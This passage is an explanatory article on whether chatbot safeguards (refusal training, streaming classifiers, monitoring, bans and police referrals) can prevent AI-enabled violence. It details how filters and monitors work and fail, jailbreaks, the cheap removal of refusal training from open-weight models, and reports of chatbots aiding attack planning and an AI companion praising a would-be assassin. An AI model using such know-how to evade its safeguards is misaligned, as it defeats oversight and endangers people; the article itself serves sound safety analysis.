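# Can AI safety tools stop AI-enabled violence? What filters and monitoring of chatbots can and cannot prevent

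## How chatbot safety tools are supposed to prevent violence

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and carry out written tasks on almost any subject. The companies that run them use filters to block answers that could help someone commit violence. They also monitor conversations and accounts for users who may be planning harm, so that they can ban those users or alert the police.

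OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) opens with mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials, then describes the steps the company takes to minimise the use of its services for such acts. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, defines misuse safeguards more narrowly, as technical measures that keep users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. That definition covers the model's output but not any attack that someone later carries out elsewhere.

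### One dangerous request, step by step

Suppose a man plans to attack the firm that fired him and asks a commercial chatbot how to make a weapon. OpenAI describes a series of safeguards in ChatGPT that would apply to such a request, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar series for Claude. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller version for a hypothetical developer.

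The earliest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests before anyone uses it. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, but to answer neutral questions about violence asked for historical, educational or preventive reasons, leaving out operational detail. A model that declines may still be capable of answering, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists refusal separately from measures that suppress the capability itself.

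A request passes through a filter before it reaches the model. A filter is a classifier that can stop a request or an answer before the user gets a result, and a classifier is a separate program that scores how likely text is to be harmful. In the design by Clymer and colleagues, an input filter checks every request, rejects harmful ones at once and logs each incident. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that the company has instructed or specially trained for the task.

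If the request gets through and the model answers, a second filter checks the request and answer together. This catches some suspicious answers to requests that looked innocent. When a classifier detects likely misuse, Anthropic can also add instructions to steer the model's answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the model from responding.

Refusal and filtering act on the current exchange. Monitoring is the automated and human review of conversations and accounts for signs of misuse, often after the user already has the answer. It can catch misuse that filters miss because, as OpenAI points out, a single message may seem harmless when a pattern across a long conversation, or across several, does not. The model's own replies can also take such patterns into account, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) concerns updates meant to help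 ChatGPT respond safely when risk emerges over time. For some kinds of misuse, chiefly in computing, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs that appear only at the account level.

When the signs are strong enough, the monitoring system flags the conversation or account as possibly dangerous. It may also wrongly flag a harmless user, such as a crime novelist. A harmless conversation or user that a safeguard flags or blocks is called a false positive. How many flags are false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all users or conversations that really are dangerous. When that share is tiny, even an accurate system can flag many harmless people for each dangerous one.

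Human reviewers then look at what the software has flagged. At OpenAI, they read the surrounding conversation and consider any pattern of behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. They may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the company's rules or refer the case for closer examination. People come in at this late stage because chatbots make decisions too fast for a person to approve each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 contributing experts, cites chat applications with millions of users as an example of this problem.

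If a reviewer finds a serious breach, OpenAI may disable the user's account, ban their other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI announced milder measures on 30 October 2026, for release over the following weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

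The last step is a referral, in which a company reports a user to the police on its own initiative. Most of OpenAI's enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. OpenAI investigates further when a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time. According to Constantin, the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

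In a referral, the company contacts the authorities about a user, and it may be the first to notice that person. Government requests go the other way and come from an agency that has already taken an interest in someone. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026.

The AI Security Institute groups safeguards by what they act on. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, keep a person who is using the chatbot from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards, such as bans, keep the person off the system. Maintenance safeguards keep the others working, which takes constant effort because users keep finding jailbreaks. These are ways of wording or arranging requests that get a model to give an answer its safeguards should stop. The worst kind is a universal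 jailbreak, which works on most or all dangerous questions in a subject. Developers look for these weaknesses through red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards to measure and repair them. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours to resist new ones.

A referral doesn't fit well into any of these categories. The company has no power to search a house or detain anyone, so it refers the problem to people who do.

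### Blocking, detection and prevention

Three different outcomes can be counted as success for a chatbot safety tool. Blocking means the chatbot withholds an answer. Detection means a person or software notices the danger. Prevention means an attack that would have happened does not happen.

A filter can block a request without preventing an attack. Suppose the filter works perfectly and the dismissed employee never gets his instructions for making a weapon. He already owns one, and asked about making another only because he thought it might be better. He carries out the attack with the weapon he has and kills people, even though the company's logs correctly record that his request was blocked.

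Suppose he had also written to the chatbot about his grievance and the week he had in mind. Monitoring flags the conversation, a reviewer reads it the next morning, and the company bans him and sends a referral to the police. Detection has worked at every stage the company controls, but the police receive only an email address and a rough location. They need four days to identify him, and he acts on the third. OpenAI has had to answer for a broadly similar gap between detection and prevention. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police to alarming chat logs connected with the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

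Prevention is also the hardest of the three to observe. If the police had reached the man on the second day and he had attacked nobody, they still could not be sure that he would have done so without them. Many people who write violent things never act on them. OpenAI's 200-odd referrals therefore don't show how many attacks were prevented. An unknown share of those users were never going to hurt anyone, and the police may not have reached the rest in time. Similarly, a dangerous answer from a chatbot doesn't always lead to harm, because the person who receives it may lose interest or fail.

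### The two chains of premises

Safety tools could stop AI-enabled violence in two ways, each of which requires several conditions to hold together.

To prevent violence by blocking a request, the system must first recognise it as dangerous, although a student or a worried parent might ask something very similar. It must also withstand evasion, including attempts to rephrase, split up or disguise the request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. Finally, the person must need the withheld answer and be unable to get it elsewhere.

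That last premise concerns uplift: how much more a person can do with the chatbot than with the other sources open to them. If the same instructions are in a library, blocking them delays the man by an afternoon. He may also be able to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring it. A company can still have good reasons to withhold information that gives no uplift. Under the rules OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT gives less detail about past mass attacks even when that detail is available elsewhere online, and Engadget mentions concern about adding to an attacker's notoriety as a reason for one of the limits. But such a rule cannot prevent an attack by making the information hard to get, because it is available elsewhere.

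Detection can prevent an attack only if four conditions are met. The person has to reveal the plan to a monitored chatbot, which excludes anyone who keeps quiet or uses an open-weight model at home. The system has to distinguish that person from everyone else who writes about violence. Someone has to act in time. Finally, the action has to stop the attack. A ban may not, because it removes the person's access to the chatbot but not their weapon or grievance.

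Each chain fails if any one of its links fails. In a hypothetical case where each link works 80 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have worked, the three-link blocking chain would work about 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the four-link detection chain about 41 per cent. Either chain would therefore miss a large share of attackers, even though each link usually works.

Having two chains helps because either can stop an attack when the other fails. With the same invented numbers, at least one chain would hold in about 71 per cent of cases if their failures were unrelated. Engineers call this approach defence-in-depth, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the use of multiple layers of independent safeguards. But it is doubtful that these two chains are independent. A man who disguises his request well enough to pass the filter may also have hidden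 his purpose from the monitoring system, and one who downloads an open-weight model avoids both. The chains can even work against each other. A refusal might lead a user to switch to an unmonitored service, and after a ban the company can no longer see what he writes.

### Why imperfect safeguards still lower risk

A chain that breaks for some people still holds for others, and a safeguard that someone can defeat may still take more time to defeat than that person will spend. Clymer and colleagues turn the second point into a calculation. Theirs is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, which divides one broad claim into smaller claims that people can test. At its centre is an estimate of annual risk:

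R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, and D is the expected damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how much time would-be attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The integral averages that chance over everyone who tries. The uplift, measured as added risk, is R with the safeguarded chatbot available minus R with no chatbot at all.

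Safeguards affect risk by changing p(t). If a person without obstacles makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r), the time needed to evade them for that many requests, so reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days. To use invented numbers again, a project that needs 100 answers at five a day takes 20 days, or 50 if evasion adds 30. Someone prepared to spend only a month on it gives up or fails, though a person willing to spend three months carries on. The safeguards therefore reduce risk even though every answer can still be obtained. In a real test, the developer would estimate E(r) by timing red-teamers as they tried to get past the safeguards.

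Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers one kind of attacker, a novice with less than $30,000 who works for more than two weeks towards large-scale harm. They concede that the argument is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, and that a developer probably could not respond in time to a threat that unfolds quickly. The model fits a long weapons project, but not the dismissed employee if he already owns a weapon. He needs few or no answers from the chatbot, so adding time to each answer hardly slows him, and stopping him depends almost entirely on detection.

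## What counts as dangerous help, and what withholding it achieves

To decide which answers are too dangerous to give, a company can ask whether an answer is specific enough to act on, whether it gives uplift (adds to what the person could already do), and whether the context suggests that the person means harm. An answer can meet one of these tests and not another. A summary of a weapons manual is specific enough to act on, but it gives no uplift to someone who already owns the manual.

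### How the three tests work together

A short calculation shows why a company needs all three. The harm to expect from giving an answer is

q × u × D

Here q is the chance that the person asking is considering an attack, u (the uplift) is how much the answer raises his chance of carrying it out successfully, and D is the damage the attack would do. Context is evidence about q, and a more specific answer usually increases u. The company has to weigh the product quD against the value of the answer to everyone else who asks.

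Suppose one in 10,000 people asking a question is considering an attack that would kill ten people. If a general explanation raises that person's chance of success by one percentage point, the expected number of deaths per answer is 0.0001 × 0.01 × 10, or one death for every 100,000 answers. Full instructions that raise it by 20 points would lead to one death for every 5,000 answers. These figures are made up, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation explains two common judgements. If an answer doesn't raise the chance of success, withholding it saves nobody, however bad the user's intentions. And if a weapon could kill thousands, the possible death toll is so large that a company may refuse almost everyone who asks about it, including people who are almost certainly innocent.

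A chemistry student might ask which laboratory reagents she must never store together, and why. Someone else could misuse a specific answer, but her textbook and the labels on the bottles carry the same warning. Answering therefore gives an attacker almost no extra help, while refusing could get her hurt. If she then asks how to make the reaction as destructive as possible, her coursework no longer explains the question.

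A novelist might ask a chatbot for a scene in which a character builds a bomb. The chatbot can't check that he is a novelist, but this hardly matters, because instructions that work in real life also work when a character speaks them. The scene depends on tension, such as the character's nerves or a neighbour at the door, so the chatbot can write it without a procedure that a reader could follow.

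The historian of terrorism is a harder case. She asks why one group's bombs failed more often than another's, a reasonable question in her field about events that may be fifty years old. An account of informers, poor training and interrupted supplies would answer much of her question. A technical account of each fault would also be history, but it would double as a list of mistakes to avoid. Though her purpose is innocent, someone planning an attack could ask in the same words and use the same answer.

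A series of answers can be dangerous even when no single answer is. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, over two weeks, about a public building's opening hours, its floor plan and its guards' working hours. A visitor, an architecture student and a job applicant might each ask one of these questions, and someone organising a large event might ask them all. A chatbot that judges each message alone will probably answer every time. To do better, it has to apply the tests to the whole series and decide how suspicious a combination of ordinary questions is.

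### Partial answers

Researchers call requests like these dual-use, because the same answer can serve a harmless purpose or a harmful one. Refusal training handles them badly if the model learns only to comply or decline, because it must then either refuse the student or give the rare attacker a full answer.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the alternative that OpenAI used for its model GPT-5. OpenAI first trains the model on examples that reason through the written safety policy. It then rewards useful answers, including indirect help such as steering the person towards a safe alternative, and penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. The training therefore focuses on what an answer would enable rather than on the intent behind the question. The method aims to reduce u while keeping most of the answer's value to honest users. In OpenAI's own comparison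 with o3, one of its earlier models, GPT-5 gave safer answers to dual-use requests, made less severe mistakes when it did fail, and was more helpful.

Partial answers also have weaknesses. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) presents a test that keeps the task the same but varies the intent suggested by the wording, from benign through ambiguous to malicious. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across these versions. Some changed their response after a minor paraphrase. Others failed to recognise that a request called for a limited answer, or recognised it but then exceeded the limits. Some answers were unsafe even though they were abstract. This failure matters most for the historian's question, because a general remark may contain the one idea that an attacker lacked.

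### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduces an update to the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI commits to intellectual freedom, the idea that people should be able to explore and debate even challenging subjects without arbitrary restrictions, but also says that a model should never provide detailed instructions for building a bomb. OpenAI takes the same approach in its April 2026 statement on community safety, though it concedes that the line between benign and harmful uses "can be subtle" and counts among the hard cases those where it can't tell whether a request is legitimate.

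OpenAI changed its limits on 30 October 2026 in a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. The broadest change is that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even if that detail is already public. It will no longer reconstruct an attack, which rules out details of the weapons and equipment and how the attacker obtained them. It also won't make detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. Both limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. According to Constantin, people can still ask how such attacks affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

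For this subject, OpenAI sets aside both intent and the usual test of uplift. The historian can't get facts from the chatbot that she can find in a newspaper archive. The concern about notoriety applies to the comparisons, since someone who wants to be remembered might treat a ranking by deaths as a target. A reconstruction could also give uplift, even if every fact in it is public, by gathering scattered details into one account that someone could copy.

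Other parts of the announcement give more weight to intent or age. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a summary based on OpenAI's post alone, reports that ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. ChatGPT would then take earlier conversations into account, which is necessary for judging the series of questions about a building. However, Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI has not defined what counts as a warning sign.

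Teenagers will lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems even when nothing suggests violent intent. OpenAI estimates who is under 18 from signals such as behaviour, so it will restrict some adults by mistake. An adult hunter mistaken for a teenager can regain access by proving his age through an outside company, Persona. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing error rates for its age estimates. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how many adults are restricted.

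### The argument that refusal is pointless

Critics of refusal often object that the information is on the internet anyway. Their argument has four premises: a chatbot learned what it knows about weapons from published text; anyone who wants that text can find it; people who find it can use it about as well as they could use the chatbot's answer; and a person whom the chatbot refuses will go and look for it. If all four are true, u is zero and refusal only inconveniences honest people.

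The claim about published text is largely right, since companies train these models on enormous collections of it. The claim that anyone can find the relevant part is weaker. A published text can still be hard to find, and hard to tell from the inaccurate ones around it. A search may return hundreds of contradictory pages, and a novice may not know which to trust, whereas a chatbot selects the information for him.

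Unlike a web page, a chatbot can also explain a step again in simpler words and respond when a user describes what went wrong. These are the reasons to doubt that searching would serve him as well, though they depend on the chatbot being right. A confident error could waste his time or injure him.

Encouragement is a separate problem, because it can raise the chance of an attack without adding any information. In 2023, a London court sentenced a man who had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. The court heard that he had told an AI companion he was an assassin, and that it had replied that it was impressed. The argument that dangerous information is already public doesn't apply to a case like this, because the chatbot supplied approval.

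Two attacks in 2025 often come up in this debate. On 1 January, a vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. The driver shot himself just before the blast, which injured seven people. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the legality of certain purchases while planning the attack. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given the driver information already on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal acts.

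Both accounts can be true. The police established that he used the chatbot, and OpenAI's reply was about where else he could have found the answers. Neither account shows whether he would have failed, taken longer or given up without the chatbot.

On 17 May, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four other people. Federal authorities said in June that records from an AI chat application, which they didn't name, showed that he had researched explosives. They also charged a second man with supplying materials for the bomb, but he died in custody before trial. If the charge was true, the bomber relied on another person for materials that a chatbot could not have supplied. The chat records don't show how much the chatbot's answers helped him.

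### What a controlled trial found

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have a chatbot with similar people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, made in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet but no AI tools. The 77 in the second could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

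Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, attempting five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, basic chatbot use. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

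The researchers had decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks. In the chatbot group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference is not statistically significant, and two more successes in the chatbot group would have reversed it.

The trial doesn't show that chatbots gave no help, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without a chatbot and 40 per cent with one. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

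More detailed measures suggest that the chatbot helped somewhat. At keeping a cell culture alive, 68.8 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbot access multiplied the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to well over twice the success rate.

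Because the classifiers were off, these estimates also put an upper limit on what a filter could have achieved with these people and models. If the true multiplier was 1.42, a perfect filter that removed all the chatbot's help and left them with the internet would have reduced success in such a task by about 30 per cent. At the top of the interval, the reduction would have been about 62 per cent. At the bottom, success would have risen, because using the chatbot made success less likely.

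The chat records and surveys help test the claim that a chatbot selects, explains and corrects information. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures. But in the task of assembling genetic material, the models often recommended the wrong items, and the chatbot group requested the correct ones no more often than the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work. In the cell culture task, the only one with enough successes to check, people who used the chatbots more did not do better.

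Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models, which are now old, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. More practised users or newer models might do much better. The study also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

### Bombs, shootings and other conventional violence

The trial measured performance on laboratory biology tasks, so its figures can't be applied directly to a bombing or a shooting. A conventional attack may need fewer skills, leaving less for a chatbot to add. But a chatbot's help may matter more when the task is one a novice could manage. In the trial, the clearest sign of benefit came in the core task that participants found easiest.

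None of the sources on conventional violence includes a trial comparing people with and without a chatbot. The closest test is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. Its staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, and GAO released the results to the public on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*. All four chatbots supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack, and GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

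That finding concerns what the chatbots would provide, not uplift. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details came from. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its investigation's scope.

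A fair comparison would give the same planning exercise to two groups of novices, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Even this would measure only how good the plans were on paper, because researchers couldn't ethically let anyone carry them out. It wouldn't measure the gap between a good answer and a finished task that was seen in the biology trial.

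### Where a refused user can go

A refusal removes the uplift, whatever its size, only if the person can't get the same help elsewhere. The biology trial gives some idea of what happens if he falls back on a search engine, because its internet group was in that position. If another company's chatbot answers him, he is in the same position as the trial's chatbot group, and the refusal has delayed him by a few minutes. If the first company bans him, he may open a new account.

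In the risk estimate by Clymer and colleagues, substitutes also limit the delay that safeguards can add to the time it takes to switch to an equally good alternative. In the earlier example, safeguards stretched a project of 100 answers from 20 days to 50, too long for a person who has only a month. Suppose he can set up another model, just as capable and with no safeguards, in two days. He then finishes the project in 22 days. If the other model gives him only two useful answers a day, he needs 52 days and still fails. The first company's safeguards therefore help most when its model is much more capable than the models without safeguards.

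Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The download is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's behaviour. Refusal training works by adjusting those numbers, and anyone who has the file can adjust them again. Filters and monitoring usually run as separate programs on a company's servers, so someone who runs the model at home doesn't have them. If the developer later finds a weakness, it can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old copies.

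Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had undone the refusal training in a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping the model's general abilities. Some people may not need to undo the training, since NBC News obtained dangerous answers from OpenAI's open-weight models in 2025.

A developer can instead try to keep the knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the data and trained several fairly small models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The filtered models resisted far more of this retraining than models with safeguards added afterwards, and the researchers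 saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool.

Filtering training data suits a narrow body of specialist knowledge. It would be much harder to use against shootings or vehicle attacks, because ordinary news, history and fiction are full of them, and a model trained on none of that material would give poor answers about the modern world. Filtering also can't change models that people have already downloaded. It can limit the dangerous help that future open-weight models add, if their developers use it and a determined person can't easily supply the missing text.

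### Whether blocked offenders switch or give up

The last premise of the public-information argument is that a person who is refused will look elsewhere. Criminologists call it displacement when an offender meets an obstacle and commits the crime anyway by changing the place, target or method. This happens less often than the argument assumes. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit, and found displacement in 26 per cent of the observations. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or forms that the measure hadn't covered. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction.

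One reason is that many offenders act on opportunity, and an obstacle gives them time to lose interest. The same may be true of someone who asks a chatbot about weapons in a moment of anger. But these evaluations mostly concern ordinary crimes such as burglary and car theft. To get around an obstacle, those offenders would often have had to find another street or learn another technique, whereas a chatbot user can open another website. People who have spent months on a plan are also less likely to drop it at the first refusal.

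Evidence on terrorism is less reassuring. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied how attacks changed after governments introduced new protections. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Stronger defences at embassies reduced attacks on them, but assassinations rose. The protections reduced the attacks they were designed to stop, which suggests that some methods are hard to replace, but not every group gave up violence.

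Controls on explosive precursors, ordinary products that can be made into explosives, are a closer parallel to withholding information. European Union rules that have applied since 2021 keep the most dangerous ones from the general public, with licences for some exceptions, even though nearly all buyers are honest. It is hard to say how many bombings such controls have prevented, because bombings are rare, police methods change over the same years, and someone who can't buy one product may look for another or choose a different weapon.

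Besides refusal, the European rules rely on reporting. Sellers must report suspicious purchases, including attempted ones, within 24 hours, so the police may learn about a buyer while he is still looking for another supplier. A chatbot company can also record the requests its model refuses, and that record may be useful even if the person finds the answer elsewhere. But it is useful only if the company can tell someone planning violence apart from students, novelists and historians, and the person planning violence may already have moved to a model that nobody monitors.

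## How filters recognise and block a dangerous answer

A chatbot's filter has to check a request and the answer to it in the few seconds before the user gets a result, usually using only the text. It needs a classifier that distinguishes requests by meaning rather than a list of forbidden words, because a chemistry student's safety question can contain the same words as a request for help with a weapon.

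Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design, named after the written rules, or constitution, behind it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version that needs much less computation. Both classifiers were aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

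### From written rules to training examples

The constitution is a plain-language list of what the filter should block and what it should allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include obtaining, making and spreading the chemicals that an international treaty controls most tightly. The permitted categories include household chemicals, common medicines, school chemistry and laboratory safety, so the filter should allow the student's question about which reagents to keep apart.

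A classifier learns from examples, but real requests for help with a chemical weapon are too rare to train one. Sharma and colleagues therefore generated examples using a language model that had not been trained to refuse. It wrote requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples, and added disguises based on known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would learn to recognise a subject however someone worded it. They also added harmless text collected from contractors.

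When Sharma and colleagues included training examples made from the permitted list, the classifiers' ability to catch attacks improved by more than 40 per cent. Without those examples, a classifier is trained on plenty of dangerous chemistry but little harmless chemistry, so it has trouble telling the two apart.

A company can use synthetic examples to respond quickly to a new danger by editing the rules and generating a new set. But real students may not write like a language model imitating them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that examples closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

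The classifier starts as a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained in how to behave. Sharma and colleagues also tried starting from a finished version of Claude, which did worse. They suspect refusal training had already trained it on a different definition of harm. It might, for instance, flag every discussion of explosives as dangerous when this filter's rules covered only chemical weapons.

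### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The original design used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The request classifier received a prompt containing the conversation and a question about whether any of it was harmful. Its score was the probability it gave to "harmful" as the next word.

Judging the answer is harder, because a chatbot displays its answer as it writes, and checking only the complete answer would keep the user waiting. The answer classifier therefore produces a new score after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. When the score passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

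Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the scores after four successive sentences are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.81. The system stops during the fourth sentence, once the score has passed 0.7, and the user keeps the three sentences already on the screen. Stopping is irreversible in the sense that a later, lower score can't restart the answer. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training by gradually shifting from the current score to the highest score so far:

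highest score so far = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the score after token t. An early false alarm in a harmless answer therefore counts as a mistake even if the score later falls.

A filter that works this way might stop an answer too late. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers that jailbreak attempts had produced. When the answer classifier blocked one, they cut the text off where the score first passed the threshold. Another language model classified 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17 per cent of all the attempts, as already containing harmful information. By that measure, most of the blocked answers were stopped before they contained anything useful.

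### What the threshold trades away

The threshold is the level of confidence the classifier must reach before the filter blocks an exchange. In a hypothetical set of one million exchanges, 100 are dangerous. With a threshold of 0.9, a filter might block 60 of the dangerous exchanges and 300 harmless ones, which are false positives. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.5, the filter might block 90 dangerous exchanges, but also 5,000 harmless ones.

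No threshold avoids this trade-off, but a better classifier reduces it by giving dangerous text higher scores and harmless text lower ones, so that the two overlap less. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data both helped.

The researchers first set limits on false positives, measured on collections of harmless requests and real conversations. They then searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those limits. For example, the filter could raise the false positive rate by no more than half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT.

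Sharma and colleagues set up an early prototype for a red-teaming exercise that gave priority to catching attacks. It refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. A later version covering the same CBRN subjects, with better training data, a longer permitted list and new thresholds, refused about 1.74 per cent.

The figure usually quoted for the original design is lower still, at 0.38 per cent. It comes from a version trained only on chemical weapons, and it measures how many more conversations Claude refused with the filter than without it. Sharma and colleagues tested 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so the increase is about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the usual margin of error is roughly 0.17 percentage points either way. The filter also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

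Filters block people who work near a forbidden subject more often than an average over all traffic suggests. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6 per cent by itself and the filter blocked another 3.4 per cent. The filter wrongly blocked 26 per cent of a set of very hard, graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5 per cent of easier exam questions. A research chemist might therefore be blocked every week.

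### Judging the request and the answer together

Some answers can be judged only together with the request. "Yes, the second one works better" is harmless in a conversation about curtains but could be dangerous in one about weapons, and a classifier that receives only the answer cannot distinguish the two cases.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It scores the request, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the request and the rest of the conversation as context. Red-teamers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in it than in the old system. But it needed 50 per cent more computing than the older filter, because a larger model had to examine every answer.

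Most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons and don't need such a careful check. The next step was a cascade, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. A false alarm by the small classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the company can set a low threshold for suspicion so that the classifier misses little.

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, which checked only about 10 per cent of traffic. If the small classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses three, checking 100 exchanges takes 100 units for the small classifier and 30 for the large one, or 130 in total. Using the large classifier on every exchange would take 300. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut the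 compute needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

The small classifier still uses 100 of the 130 units of computation, or 77 per cent. To save much more, the researchers had to make this first check use almost no computation.

### Linear probes

They did this by reusing work that Claude had already done. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it needs to produce the next token and normally discards. A linear probe is a short calculation that turns those numbers into an estimate of whether the exchange is harmful:

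p(y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

The left-hand side is the probability that the exchange is harmful (y = 1), given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ. On the right, ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, and W is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns in training. To calculate Wᵀψₜ, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b, also learned, moves the total up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then converts this total, z, into a number between 0 and 1.

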